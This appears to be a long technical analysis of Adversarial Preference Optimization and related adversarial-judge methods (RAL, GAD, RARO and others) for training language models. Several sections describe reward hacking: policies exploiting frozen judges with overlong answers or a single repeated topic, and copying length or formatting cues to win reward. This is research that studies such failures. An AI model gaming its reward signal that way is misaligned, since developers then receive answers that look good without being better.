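In round one, the policy's sample suggests trying to relax more. The reward model scores the reference answer 2.0 and the sample 0.5, for a loss of 0.20. The reward model learns to score specific advice higher. The policy trains on similar prompts, such as how to wake up earlier, but not on this one. Its answers to those prompts become more specific.

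By round two, the policy answers the sleep question with a plan that has headings. Partway through its retraining, the reward model again scores the reference answer 2.0 and scores a sensible plan 1.8, for a loss of 0.60. Another of the four plans includes an invented supplement dose but scores 2.4, because the reward model has learned from the human pairs to score answers with extra tips higher.

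| Sample | Score | Predicted chance that people prefer the reference answer | Loss | Force widening the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague sentence | 0.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sensible plan | 1.8 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Plan with invented dose | 2.4 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The last column shows how fast the loss falls as the gap widens, which is one minus the predicted chance. This rate rises as the policy's samples score closer to the reference answer, and rises further once a sample scores higher. This is useful for the plan with the invented dose, because the reward model gets a strong correction on a kind of answer that the old labels may never have included. But the correction would be just as strong if the plan that scored 2.4 were truly better than the reference answer.

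### When the reference answer is no longer better

APO uses a rule, instead of a person, to label the reference answer as better than the sample. The main objection to APO is that this pseudo-label becomes false as the policy improves.

If the reward model's predictions in the table are right, 18% of people would prefer the vague sentence to the reference answer, and 45% would prefer the sensible plan. APO's labels set both figures to zero. If the labels reflected people's actual choices, they would already match the predictions, and the forces at these scores would cancel out. The whole force of 0.45 on the sensible plan therefore comes from labels that people would have reversed.

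A GAN doesn't have this problem because its labels only record where a sample came from, so they stay correct however good the generator becomes. APO also labels answers by their source, but it treats the label as a judgement of quality. This error does the most harm when the policy's answers are as good as the reference answers but look different. For example, if the policy tends to write lists with headings and the reference answers are in paragraphs, the reward model can learn that lists with headings are bad. If the answers looked the same, the reward model couldn't tell them apart, and its training updates would mostly cancel out.

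How soon this happens depends on where the reference answers come from. The APO team assumed that GPT-4's answers were good enough references for 7-billion-parameter models, which was reasonable for at least the first few rounds. In the summarisation project, by contrast, labellers already preferred the trained policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own. A developer training one of the strongest models available may have no better model to supply reference answers.

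The reply to this objection is that the old human pairs hold the reward model back. Some algebra shows how much. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answers like the reference answer to answers like the sample, and the old pairs contain comparisons of just this kind. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero shows that the reward model will predict a share of

$$\frac{1+\beta_2\,p}{1+\beta_2}.$$

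This is a weighted average of the true share and the 100% that APO's rule assumes.

| $\beta_2$ | Prediction if the true share is 82% | If it is 50% | If it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| 1 | 91% | 75% | 68% |
| 10 | 84% | 55% | 41% |

At a win rate of 35%, roughly that of the Reddit posters' summaries, the reward model ranks the two kinds of answer correctly only if $\beta_2$ is above about 3.3. The code released with *Adversarial Preference Optimization* sets "apo_loss_coeff" to 0.1, but its documentation doesn't explain which part of the loss this coefficient multiplies. The name suggests the first term, in which case $\beta_2$ would be 10 and the human pairs would dominate. If it multiplies the second term, $\beta_2$ is 0.1 and the human pairs provide almost no restraint.

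Even a large $\beta_2$ helps only where the old pairs are relevant. A $\beta_2$ of 10 has the effect of 1 if one old pair in ten involves the kind of difference that separates the policy's answers from the reference answers, and the effect of 0.1 if one in a hundred does. Labels on one-sentence answers, for example, contain very little information about whether a plan with headings is better than a good paragraph. The restraint is therefore weakest on the answers that have changed most. Increasing $\beta_2$ further does not fully solve this, because a reward model fitted mainly to the old pairs learns little about the new answers.

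The reply works while the reference answers are clearly better than the policy's, because the assumed labels are then mostly true. It also works while the old pairs cover the differences that matter. It may fail once the policy's answers are as good as the reference answers but in a style that the old pairs don't cover. To detect this, a developer can add 400 comparisons between the policy's answers and the reference answers to each round's audit. Once people choose the reference answer only about half the time, the developer needs better reference answers or a different source of labels.

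### Whether the game settles down

Critics also point out that adversarial games of this kind are not guaranteed to converge. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that GAN training reaches the right solution, but their proof assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and that the generator's distribution can change freely. Real training changes a neural network's parameters instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a guide to GANs, states that the proof does not apply there because it depends on convexity. A survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

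Adversarial training can cycle instead of converging. Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but players who take turns making small gradient steps circle around it indefinitely. In APO, the policy could similarly move from long lists to heavy reassurance when the reward model starts penalising lists, then return to lists once the reward model has trained on a round of reassuring answers. Retraining the reward model from the pretrained model each time makes this more likely, because the latest pairs include none of the earlier lists.

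APO is also further from the theory than a GAN. After the switch to the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward model and the policy no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, so a proof about the original objective would not cover the procedure developers run.

Researchers have obtained guarantees for related games under stronger assumptions. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, proved convergence for a game between two policies, but only in a tabular setting, not for neural networks. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, proved convergence only near a solution where the objective is suitably curved. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead bounds how much preference data a game between a policy and a model needs.

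The lack of a convergence guarantee is a less serious objection than the false labels. Ordinary RLHF with neural networks has no general proof of convergence either, and a developer who plans three rounds needs each round to improve the policy but doesn't need training to reach an equilibrium. The developer can check for improvement with a small human audit after each round.

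## What the APO experiments show and leave untested

According to its abstract, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* lets a reward model adapt to the policy's changing answers without additional annotation. The experiments show only that a reward model also trained on GPT-4's answers agreed better with old human labels, and that policies trained with it scored somewhat higher than those trained without it.

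The paper's first version, from 2023, compared APO only with rejection sampling, and the version published in August 2024 added comparisons with RRHF and DPO. All the policies have 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current models, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores themselves.

### Models, data and measures

The team's starting policies were Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Alpaca-2, a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned the same way. The human data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which the team split into 20,000 prompts for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy.

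The baseline reward model trained only on the 20,000 human pairs. The APO reward model trained on those and the 80,000 pairs of GPT-4 and policy answers. Both started from LLaMA-7B and made one pass over their data.

The team tested the reward models on about 4,700 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's test set and another 10,000 from the policy's share of the training data. To test the policies, they trained two more reward models as automatic judges, one on all 86,000 human training pairs and the other on those pairs plus two other preference datasets, WebGPT and GPT4LLM. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared some of the answers.

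### The reward model's accuracy

| Reward model | Source of the rejected answers in APO's pairs | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 20,000 human pairs | – | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, round one | Alpaca | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round one | Alpaca-2 | 67.1% | 0.037 |
| APO, round two | Alpaca after one round | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round three | Alpaca after two rounds | 67.6% | 0.031 |
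| Automatic judge, 86,000 human pairs | – | 72.3% | 0.010 |

With 4,700 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the first-round gain of 3.7 points is too large to come from chance in the choice of test pairs. On the 10,000 other pairs, the gain was 2.8 points. Razin and colleagues found that training only on a policy's own answers made a reward model much less accurate on the original dataset, so APO's extra pairs improved accuracy there more than one might have expected.

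The last row allows a rough estimate of the gain's value. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of pairs, a reward model would need about 41,000 human pairs to reach 67.6%. APO's extra data was therefore worth about 21,000 more human labels, which would cost $10,000 to $21,000 at the generic price. This estimate is crude because it rests on two points, and it applies to labels on old answers, not fresh ones. But GPT-4's answers would cost about $20 at the machine price used earlier, so even a much smaller benefit would justify the expense.

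The improvement after round one is less convincing, because accuracy rose by only 0.8 points between the first and third rounds and each figure comes from a single training run. Taking the first-round samples from Alpaca-2 instead of Alpaca raised accuracy by 0.3 points, as much as the second round did.

Calibration got slightly worse, with the error rising from 0.019 for the baseline to 0.031 for APO. Both are fairly low, since even a perfectly calibrated reward model would show an error of about 0.01 on a test set this size with ten bins. Some increase is to be expected, because the labels are based on the assumption that everyone prefers the reference answer.

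### The trained policies

These are the average scores from the second automatic judge after one round of policy training.

| Training method | Alpaca | Alpaca with APO | Alpaca-2 | Alpaca-2 with APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.246 | – | 1.272 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 2.179 | – | 2.310 | – |
| Rejection sampling | 1.546 | 1.610 | 1.582 | 1.623 |
| RRHF | 1.719 | 1.988 | 2.201 | 2.302 |
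| DPO | 2.345 | 2.614 | 2.445 | 2.633 |

APO raised the score in all six comparisons, and the first judge also scored the APO policy higher in all six. The gains range from 0.04 to 0.27. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.27 difference in the judge's scores predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 57% of the time. For rejection sampling, the prediction is only 51% to 52%. The training method mattered more, since switching from rejection sampling to DPO without APO added 0.80 on Alpaca and 0.86 on Alpaca-2.

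The first judge is probably fairer, because it was trained only on human labels. The second judge's extra training data included GPT4LLM, which comes from work on instruction tuning with GPT-4 and may have biased that judge towards GPT-4's style. After allowing for their different score ranges, the two judges' results mostly agree, except for DPO on Alpaca, where APO's gain was 0.269 under the second judge and 0.074 under the first.

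Both judges also closely resemble the reward models they check, since they started from the same LLaMA-7B model and their training data included the same 20,000 human pairs. Neither trained on human judgements of Alpaca's answers, so a policy could exploit a mistake that its reward model shares with the judges and still score well. The first judge scored Alpaca-2 with APO and DPO at 2.085, above the 1.961 it gave Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained using over a million human comparisons. The second judge ranked them the other way round. Alpaca-2 may really have been better on these prompts, but it had also been trained for the kind of preference that the first judge had learned.

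The win rates against the untrained Alpaca-2 are less clear-cut:

| Training method | Without APO | With APO |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 57% | 58% |
| RRHF | 75.5% | 80% |
| DPO | 76% | 77.5% |

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* doesn't name the judge for these figures. They are all whole or half percentages, which fits the human evaluation, where annotators judged answers to 100 prompts and a tie counted as half a win. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 78% has a margin of error of about eight points, so none of the three differences is distinguishable from chance. Reliably detecting a difference like RRHF's 4.5 points would take about 1,300 prompts per policy if the two sets of judgements were independent.

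The team also had GPT-4 and human annotators directly compare the Alpaca-2 policies trained with and without APO, and reports that both favoured APO. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, which reduces the effect of position on its judgement. But GPT-4 had also written most of the reference answers, which could bias its judgement. The team also told it to put helpfulness first and to look for "abundant" information, which could favour longer answers even if they were no better. The human comparison avoids the first problem, but it used 100 prompts, which can reveal only a large difference.

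### What the ablations separate

The team removed or changed parts of the reward model's training to see which ones mattered.

| Reward model in round one | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Full APO | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO without the human-pair term | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Further training without APO's pairs | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| APO with a WGAN-style loss | 63.9% | 0.067 |
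| APO continuing from an earlier reward model | 64.2% | 0.057 |

Without the human pairs, the reward model was only 6.6 points better than guessing. Learning to recognise GPT-4's answers is therefore a weak substitute for learning what people prefer. In the full method, the human pairs accounted for most of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

The WGAN-style version used the raw difference in scores instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Its accuracy was 2.8 points lower and its calibration error was twice as high, which supports the choice of the Bradley–Terry loss.

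In the ablation, further training on the human pairs alone raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, which suggests that repeating the same pairs would not have closed the gap, although the baseline may look undertrained. With the batch size of 64 in the code released with *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, one pass over 20,000 pairs is only about 310 updates, and the learning rate is still warming up for the first 100.

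The ablation removed the GPT-4 answers and the policy's answers together, so it does not show which part of APO's extra data helped. The accuracy figures also combine helpfulness and harmlessness. About a quarter of the reference answers were stock refusals, so the reward model may have learned mainly that refusing a harmful request is good. That would be useful, but it would have little to do with keeping up with a changing policy. Separate accuracies for the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the test set would help settle this.

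The last ablation continued training the existing reward model instead of restarting from LLaMA-7B. Its first-round accuracy was 64.2%, 2.5 points below the full method and 0.6 points above further training on the human pairs alone. If this run and the human-pairs run both started from the baseline reward model, as their descriptions suggest, APO's pairs added 3.7 points to a reward model restarted from LLaMA-7B but only 0.6 points to one that had already trained on the human pairs. Memorisation of the repeated pairs would explain why restarting works better.

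The continued reward model had an accuracy of 63.6% in round two and 64.2% in round three, while its calibration error rose to 0.087 and then 0.093. This version of APO still produced the best policy of round two, beating both rejection sampling with the baseline reward model and ordinary APO, but it failed to improve the policy in round three. The team links the failure to poor calibration, but rejection sampling uses only the order of the scores, so calibration cannot be the direct cause. Memorisation or overoptimisation seems more likely. The change between rounds makes it risky to judge an iterative method by its first round, and RRHF and DPO were run for only one round each.

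### Whether the reward model adapted

The APO experiments measured the reward model's accuracy only on the fixed dataset, whose answers came from Anthropic's 2022 models and not from Alpaca or the policies trained from it. The results therefore don't show that the reward model adapts to the new policy. That would require evidence that the APO reward model ranks the new policy's answers more accurately than a reward model trained without updated pairs.

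The timing also counts against adaptation as the main explanation. About four-fifths of the total gain in accuracy appeared in round one, when the negative examples came from Alpaca before any preference training. The policy had not yet changed, so there was no drift to adapt to. APO may have helped with the mismatch between Alpaca's answers and those in Anthropic's data, but that mismatch is a difference between two starting models. All the policy scores in the table above have the same limitation because they come from the first round.

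Only the three-round experiment with rejection sampling tests what happens as the policy changes. In that experiment, APO's reported advantage over ordinary rejection sampling grew with each round, which is the best evidence for the headline claim. A reward model that adapts would produce this pattern, but so would one that was better from the start, because its advantage could build up each time the policy trained on its choices. The team would have needed a third policy, whose reward model learned from the GPT-4 answers but never received updated samples, to tell these explanations apart.

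Rejection sampling is also an easy test. In the first round, it raised Alpaca's score by 0.30, while DPO raised it by 1.10. The team therefore ran their longest experiment with the method that seems to have changed the policy least. They acknowledge that they did not test APO with PPO, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors by repeatedly sampling and updating against it. A test with PPO would be much stronger evidence of whether APO can prevent overoptimisation.

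None of the APO experiments used fresh human labels, and the baseline received neither the 20,000 GPT-4 answers nor anything equivalent in their place. The results therefore show that adding GPT-4's answers is better than adding nothing, but not how many fresh human labels those answers could replace.

### Reference answers in APO and in fine-tuning

A developer with 20,000 good answers could also fine-tune the policy to imitate them. The team tried this and concluded that using the answers in APO can be more effective.

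The scores only partly support this. On Alpaca, fine-tuning scored 2.179 according to the second judge. APO scored lower with rejection sampling (1.610) and RRHF (1.988), and higher only with DPO (2.614). But DPO alone, which used no reference answers, already beat fine-tuning with 2.345, so APO accounts for about three-fifths of the final lead. The Alpaca-2 results are slightly more favourable, since RRHF with APO was almost level with fine-tuning according to the second judge and ahead according to the first.

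Fine-tuning on the reference answers raised Alpaca's score by 0.93, from 1.246, while adding the same answers to DPO through APO raised the score by 0.27, from 2.345. Fine-tuning looks far stronger by this measure, but the comparison is unfair to APO in turn, because a policy that already scores higher is probably harder to improve. The fair test would be to fine-tune Alpaca on the reference answers first, then run DPO with the baseline reward model. If that policy scored above the 2.614 that DPO reached with APO, the developer would do better to use the answers for fine-tuning. It would also be worth fine-tuning on the answers and then using them again in APO.

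Fine-tuning also takes much less compute. It trains on 20,000 answers, whereas one round of APO samples another 80,000 answers for the reward model and 264,000 for the policy.

### Later work on similar games

There seems to be no published replication of the APO experiments, and later papers on similar methods have not filled the gap.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Online Preference Optimization via Reinforcement Learning*, discuss APO among online methods that, in their view, still need additional human labels. Their own method, IOPO, replaces the game between a policy and a reward model with one between two language models that train on existing human preference pairs. They compared it with iterative DPO, for which Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 labelled new answers. They cite APO as one inspiration for that baseline, but the baseline has no reference answers or adversarial reward model,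 so the comparison doesn't test APO.

The results also show that the differences between these methods can be small. On 250 real user requests, human annotators gave IOPO an average score of 2.176 out of 3, iterative DPO 2.152 and the original supervised model 2.156. When ERNIE 3.5 compared IOPO's answers with iterative DPO's, IOPO won 13 comparisons, lost 11 and tied 204, and the remaining 22 fell into a separate category.

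*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) keeps the game between policy and reward model but collects new preference labels in every round. It restricts the reward functions to those that fit the collected labels nearly as well as the best one, then seeks a policy that improves on the previous round's policy even under the least favourable of them. APO's human-pair term has a similar purpose but relies on the same 20,000 pairs throughout, whereas Jia's constraint becomes more informative as new labels arrive.

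Jia proves that the method approaches the best possible policy, assuming that people's preferences follow a linear function of fixed features. The number of labels needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The proof shows that a game of this kind can work with fresh labels, but not whether one can work without them.

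A third method, *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025), drops the adaptation. It collects answers from a larger "teacher" model in advance and rewards the policy for resembling them sentence by sentence. A fixed discriminator, never trained against the policy, measures the resemblance. Yong Dai, apparently the same researcher who worked on APO, is a co-author. The experiments used Qwen3 models and instructions that a program could check, such as a required format.

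Adding this reward to GRPO raised the instruction-following score from 74.1 to 79.6 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and from 86.9 to 88.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The abstract gives larger gains of 5.8 and 3.8 points, but these come from comparing a two-stage version of the method with GRPO alone. The two-stage version scored 2.5 and 0.9 points higher than the same two stages without the new reward.

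These results make it more plausible that much of APO's benefit came from the reference answers rather than the adversarial updates. They don't prove it, because Qian and colleagues did not include a version in which the discriminator kept training. A program that checks the answers also removes much of the uncertainty that makes reward models unreliable on open-ended questions.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

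A decisive experiment would start several copies of one policy from the same point and change only the reward model's data.

| Version | Data for the reward model in each round |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The original human pairs |
| Static references | The human pairs, plus reference answers paired with the first policy's answers |
| APO | The human pairs, plus reference answers paired with the current policy's answers |
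| Fresh labels | The human pairs, plus new human comparisons of the current policy's answers |

Every version should retrain its reward model on the same schedule, since retraining alone can improve results. The experiment should run for at least three rounds with several random seeds and include PPO or GRPO, so that the policy changes enough to make the reward model unreliable.

Comparing APO with a version that uses static references isolates the effect of updating the samples. If the reward model adapts, APO's advantage should be close to zero at the start and grow as the policy changes. If the two versions perform equally well throughout, the benefit comes from the reference answers, and developers can skip the adversarial rounds.

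People would then label pairs in which both answers came from the latest APO policy, and the developer would check how often each reward model agreed with them. Pairing a policy answer with a reference answer would make the test too easy, because APO trains the reward model to tell those apart. If two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a three-point difference in accuracy takes about 1,700 labels. People would also compare the final APO policy directly with each of the other three. With 1,000 prompts per comparison, the margin of error would be about three points. The labels and comparisons together would cost $2,350 to $4,700 at the generic price.

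Setting an equal budget for fresh labels is harder. At machine prices, the 20,000 reference answers cost about as much as 20 to 40 human labels, so APO would win almost automatically on an equal budget. If people write the answers, the break-even formula gives a reasonable number of comparisons to buy instead. If a machine writes them, a more useful test would measure how many fresh labels it takes to match APO's performance. Running the last version twice for three rounds, once with 1,000 new pairs per round and once with 5,000, would take 18,000 labels in total and cost $9,000 to $18,000.

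A developer could begin with a much smaller test. APO's code is public, and its data includes four answers from the original Alpaca to each training prompt. Labelling about 1,700 pairs of those answers, on prompts that neither reward model trained on, would show whether APO's first-round improvement extends to the policy's own answers. If it doesn't, there is little reason to pay for the later rounds.

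## Adversarial training from reference answers alone

APO still relies on 20,000 human preference pairs to keep its reward model in line with people's choices. Several teams have since tried to do without them by training a judge to tell reference answers from the policy's answers and using the judge's output as the policy's reward. A developer would then need only good reference answers and no human comparisons, old or new.

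APO's reward model predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance once the team removed the human pairs, which makes training from reference answers alone look unpromising. But the newer methods update the judge far more often, and some use a much larger one. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) presents the most ambitious of these methods, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL).

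### How RAL works

In RAL, the policy writes its reasoning and then a final answer. The judge is a separate language model that receives the prompt and the final answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for one from the policy. The reward for an answer is the probability the judge assigns to A.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy samples several answers to each prompt, eight in most of the experiments.
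2. The judge scores them. An answer in the wrong format gets zero and doesn't enter the judge's training data.
3. GRPO updates the policy on these scores, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the initial policy.
4. The judge trains on the new answers, which count as B, and on the reference answers to the same prompts, which count as A.

Each cycle covers only 64 or 128 prompts, whereas the policy in APO trains on 66,000 before its reward model changes.

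Frequent updates can make the judge too strong. If it recognises nearly every policy answer, three answers might score 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these scores push the policy as hard as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would, although such small differences are mostly noise. RAL therefore tracks a moving average of the judge's accuracy and skips the judge's update while that average is above a threshold, which was 75% in most experiments and 90% for multiplication. After a set number of consecutive skips, usually 50, the judge trains anyway so that it doesn't fall too far behind the policy.

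The largest experiment added two more safeguards. A third of the judge's training examples came from replay, which pairs the policy's answers from up to 500 batches earlier with their references so that the judge doesn't forget tricks the policy used before. A second copy of the judge set the rewards. After each update, its weights moved 0.5% of the way towards those of the copy in training, so closing half of any gap took about 140 updates. This stops the reward from changing abruptly.

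### What a perfect judge would reward

Goodfellow and colleagues had worked out what a perfect judge would output after training on equal numbers of both kinds of answer:

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of reference answers and $\pi$ is the policy. An answer that is three times as common among the references as among the policy's answers scores 0.75. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, showed that the policy's average reward from such a judge is highest, at 0.5, when the two distributions are identical. Every answer then scores 0.5, so GRPO has no training signal.

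This reward discourages the policy from overusing one kind of answer. Suppose that 1% of the references and 0.5% of the policy's answers are about one narrow topic. Those answers score 0.67, so training makes them more common. If they grew to half of the policy's output, their score would fall to 0.02. A frozen judge would still give them 0.67, and the policy could earn that score every time by writing about nothing else.

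### Results on tasks with right answers

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks where a program, called a verifier, can check the answers. For RAL, they used the verifier only to measure the results, not for training. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, combining three or four numbers to reach a target by editing a short Python file (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure.

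| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Reward from a verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier's reward times judge's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

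The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, which include 0.2 for a wrong solution in the right format. The others are accuracies.

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL's leads over the verifier are too small to rule out chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about two points. RAL also trained for longer, and the team reported each run's best result on the evaluation set, which favours runs with more checkpoints. RAL appears to have matched the verifier on these two tasks, which is still impressive for a method that never checks an answer during training.

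RAL clearly outperformed GRPO with a verifier on SMILES-to-formula. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the verifier gives them the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from that group. RAL's judge still scores some wrong answers above others, which probably explains its faster progress. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same references did far better than either method. It also needs much less compute, so it is a sensible first choice for a developer who has reference answers.

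Larger judges did better on all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with smaller judges levelled off or got worse. Only the 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the size of the policy, overtook the verifier.

The judge had slightly more than "reference samples alone". Its prompt for Countdown-Code lists the rules of a valid solution, and its prompt for multiplication describes the references as exact products. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code references, and the team used a program to discard any that were wrong. The judge therefore had a description of correctness and error-free examples, which together define a correct answer more completely than anyone can define a helpful one.

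### Abstracts for research grants

The most realistic experiment had no verifier. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants from their titles, with about 20,000 real abstracts as references. The judge had 235 billion parameters.

People with a biomedical PhD, or working towards one, then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly in 55% of comparisons for the trained policy, where guessing would give 50%, and in 44% for the policy before training. Both figures have a margin of error of about nine points, so the improvement could be due to chance. For abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 37%, 27% and 21%.

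Five language models doing the same task provide clearer evidence of a change. They were wrong at most 4% of the time when judging the untrained policy's abstracts and 35% when judging the trained policy's. They could still tell most of RAL's abstracts from real ones, even though the human experts could not.

### What happens when the judge stops learning

In another experiment, Bou and colleagues prompted the policy to write a plausible research abstract. The prompt didn't name a field, but all the references were biomedical. They compared RAL with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt did name the field. The judge was given a real and a generated abstract and labelled one as real.

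The reward from the frozen judge rose steadily, but the policy's abstracts became more and more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical topic. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity fell and then recovered.

This result fits the theory, but the two judges also differed in ways other than whether they kept learning. Haiku never trained on the references, and it gave only rewards of 0 or 1.

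Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) trains a smaller chat model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Its judge scores each answer and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, with GPT-5-Chat's answer as the winner. This is APO's loss without the human-labelled pairs. The judge updates with every batch.

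One judge was trained on answers from a fixed policy and then frozen, while another kept training alongside the policy. After about 300 steps, the policy trained against the frozen judge began to exploit it, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training with the updated judge remained stable for thousands of steps.

This is close to the comparison missing from the APO experiments, between a reward model trained on static samples and one trained on current samples. It is good evidence that updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers prevents at least one kind of overoptimisation without human labels. It doesn't show that the updated reward model agreed with human judgements of those answers.

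### What each method needs

Three other methods also train a judge alongside the policy, and two of them need more than reference answers.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses only reference answers, as RAL does, but its judge works differently. Its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), has one language model act as both policy and judge. As judge, the model reasons in writing about a reference answer and a policy answer, then either picks the one it thinks is the reference or declares a tie. On mathematics, the judge's reward is 1 for a correct pick, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong pick, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure.

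Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL) needs references that include the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train the R-AIRL judge to score the reasoning itself, either at every token, at every fifteenth token, or only at the end. Scoring only at the end usually produced the best policy.

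Damani and colleagues' method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), needs a verifier as well as references. It multiplies the verifier's reward by the judge's probability, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however closely it resembles a reference.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Key result |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | Reference answers | Matched a verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code |
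| RARO | Reference answers | 57.5% on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, against 66.2% with a verifier and 49.3% for the best other method without one |
| GAD | Answers from a stronger model | A 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 on chat prompts, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat |
| R-AIRL | Reference answers with reasoning | Beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task |
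| VARL | Reference answers and a verifier | Raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as people's |

All five methods need some way to keep the policy and the judge balanced. VARL keeps the judge from becoming too strong with a gate like RAL's, with a threshold of 80%. R-AIRL keeps the judge from being too weak by updating it three times for every policy update. GAD first trains both models on the references. Skipping this warm-up for the judge lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

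Replay has the strongest evidence. On DeepMath, removing it reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter RARO policy from 41.3% to 35.4%. Without replay, the judge's reward began to swing after about 300 steps, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the policy cycling through old exploits that the judge no longer detected. Eventually the judge rated every comparison a tie. APO has no replay to prevent this cycling.

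### When the judge learns style instead of quality

These methods fail mainly when some superficial feature reveals where an answer came from. The judge can then succeed without learning anything about quality, and the policy learns to copy that feature.

Damani and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy to write stories, using human-written stories as references. A judge that read the full text relied heavily on length. The policy adjusted the length of its stories to match, the judge adjusted in turn, and story length swung widely during training.

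Their bug-fixing experiment shows a less obvious version. When they removed the verifier and used only the judge's reward, the policy learned to make small edits like those in the human fixes but did not fix more bugs. The size of an edit is easier to judge than whether a program works, which takes careful reasoning.

Fanconi and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this shortcut. When they treated every expert solution as a positive example and every policy solution as a negative one, a 3-billion-parameter policy scored 31% on school mathematics problems. The judge's reward correlated more strongly with formatting (0.28) than with correctness (0.18).

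Their remedy is to use policy solutions as both positives and negatives, depending on whether the final answer matches the expert's. A solution's source then no longer reveals its label, and accuracy rose to 56%. The team also added negatives made by inserting errors into expert solutions, such as a changed number or a flipped sign. These barely changed the policy's accuracy but made the judge better at choosing among several solutions. With both changes, the reward's correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and its correlation with formatting fell to 0.11.

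This also addresses APO's false labels, since good policy answers no longer count as bad examples. But it works only when a program can compare final answers, and such a program is already a rough verifier. Two good plans for sleeping better will almost never match word for word, so for requests like that a developer would need another way to decide which of the policy's answers count as positive.

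Another remedy is to limit what the judge reads. RAL withholds the reasoning and removes line breaks and extra spaces. For Countdown-Code, its judge receives only the arithmetic expression and whether the policy altered the test file. VARL's judge reads another model's short summary of each story's plot, style and tone, which made training steadier and raised the reward from the verifier. But the judge can't assess anything the summary omits. For example, a summary of a sleep plan might mention that the plan recommends a supplement but leave out the invented dose.

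Bou and colleagues suggest that continued training may also remove shortcuts. Once the policy's answers are as long as the references, the judge can no longer use length to tell them apart and has to find a deeper difference. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, as this account predicts. The team read only some of the output, but also noticed that later abstracts linked hypotheses to proposed experiments more coherently.

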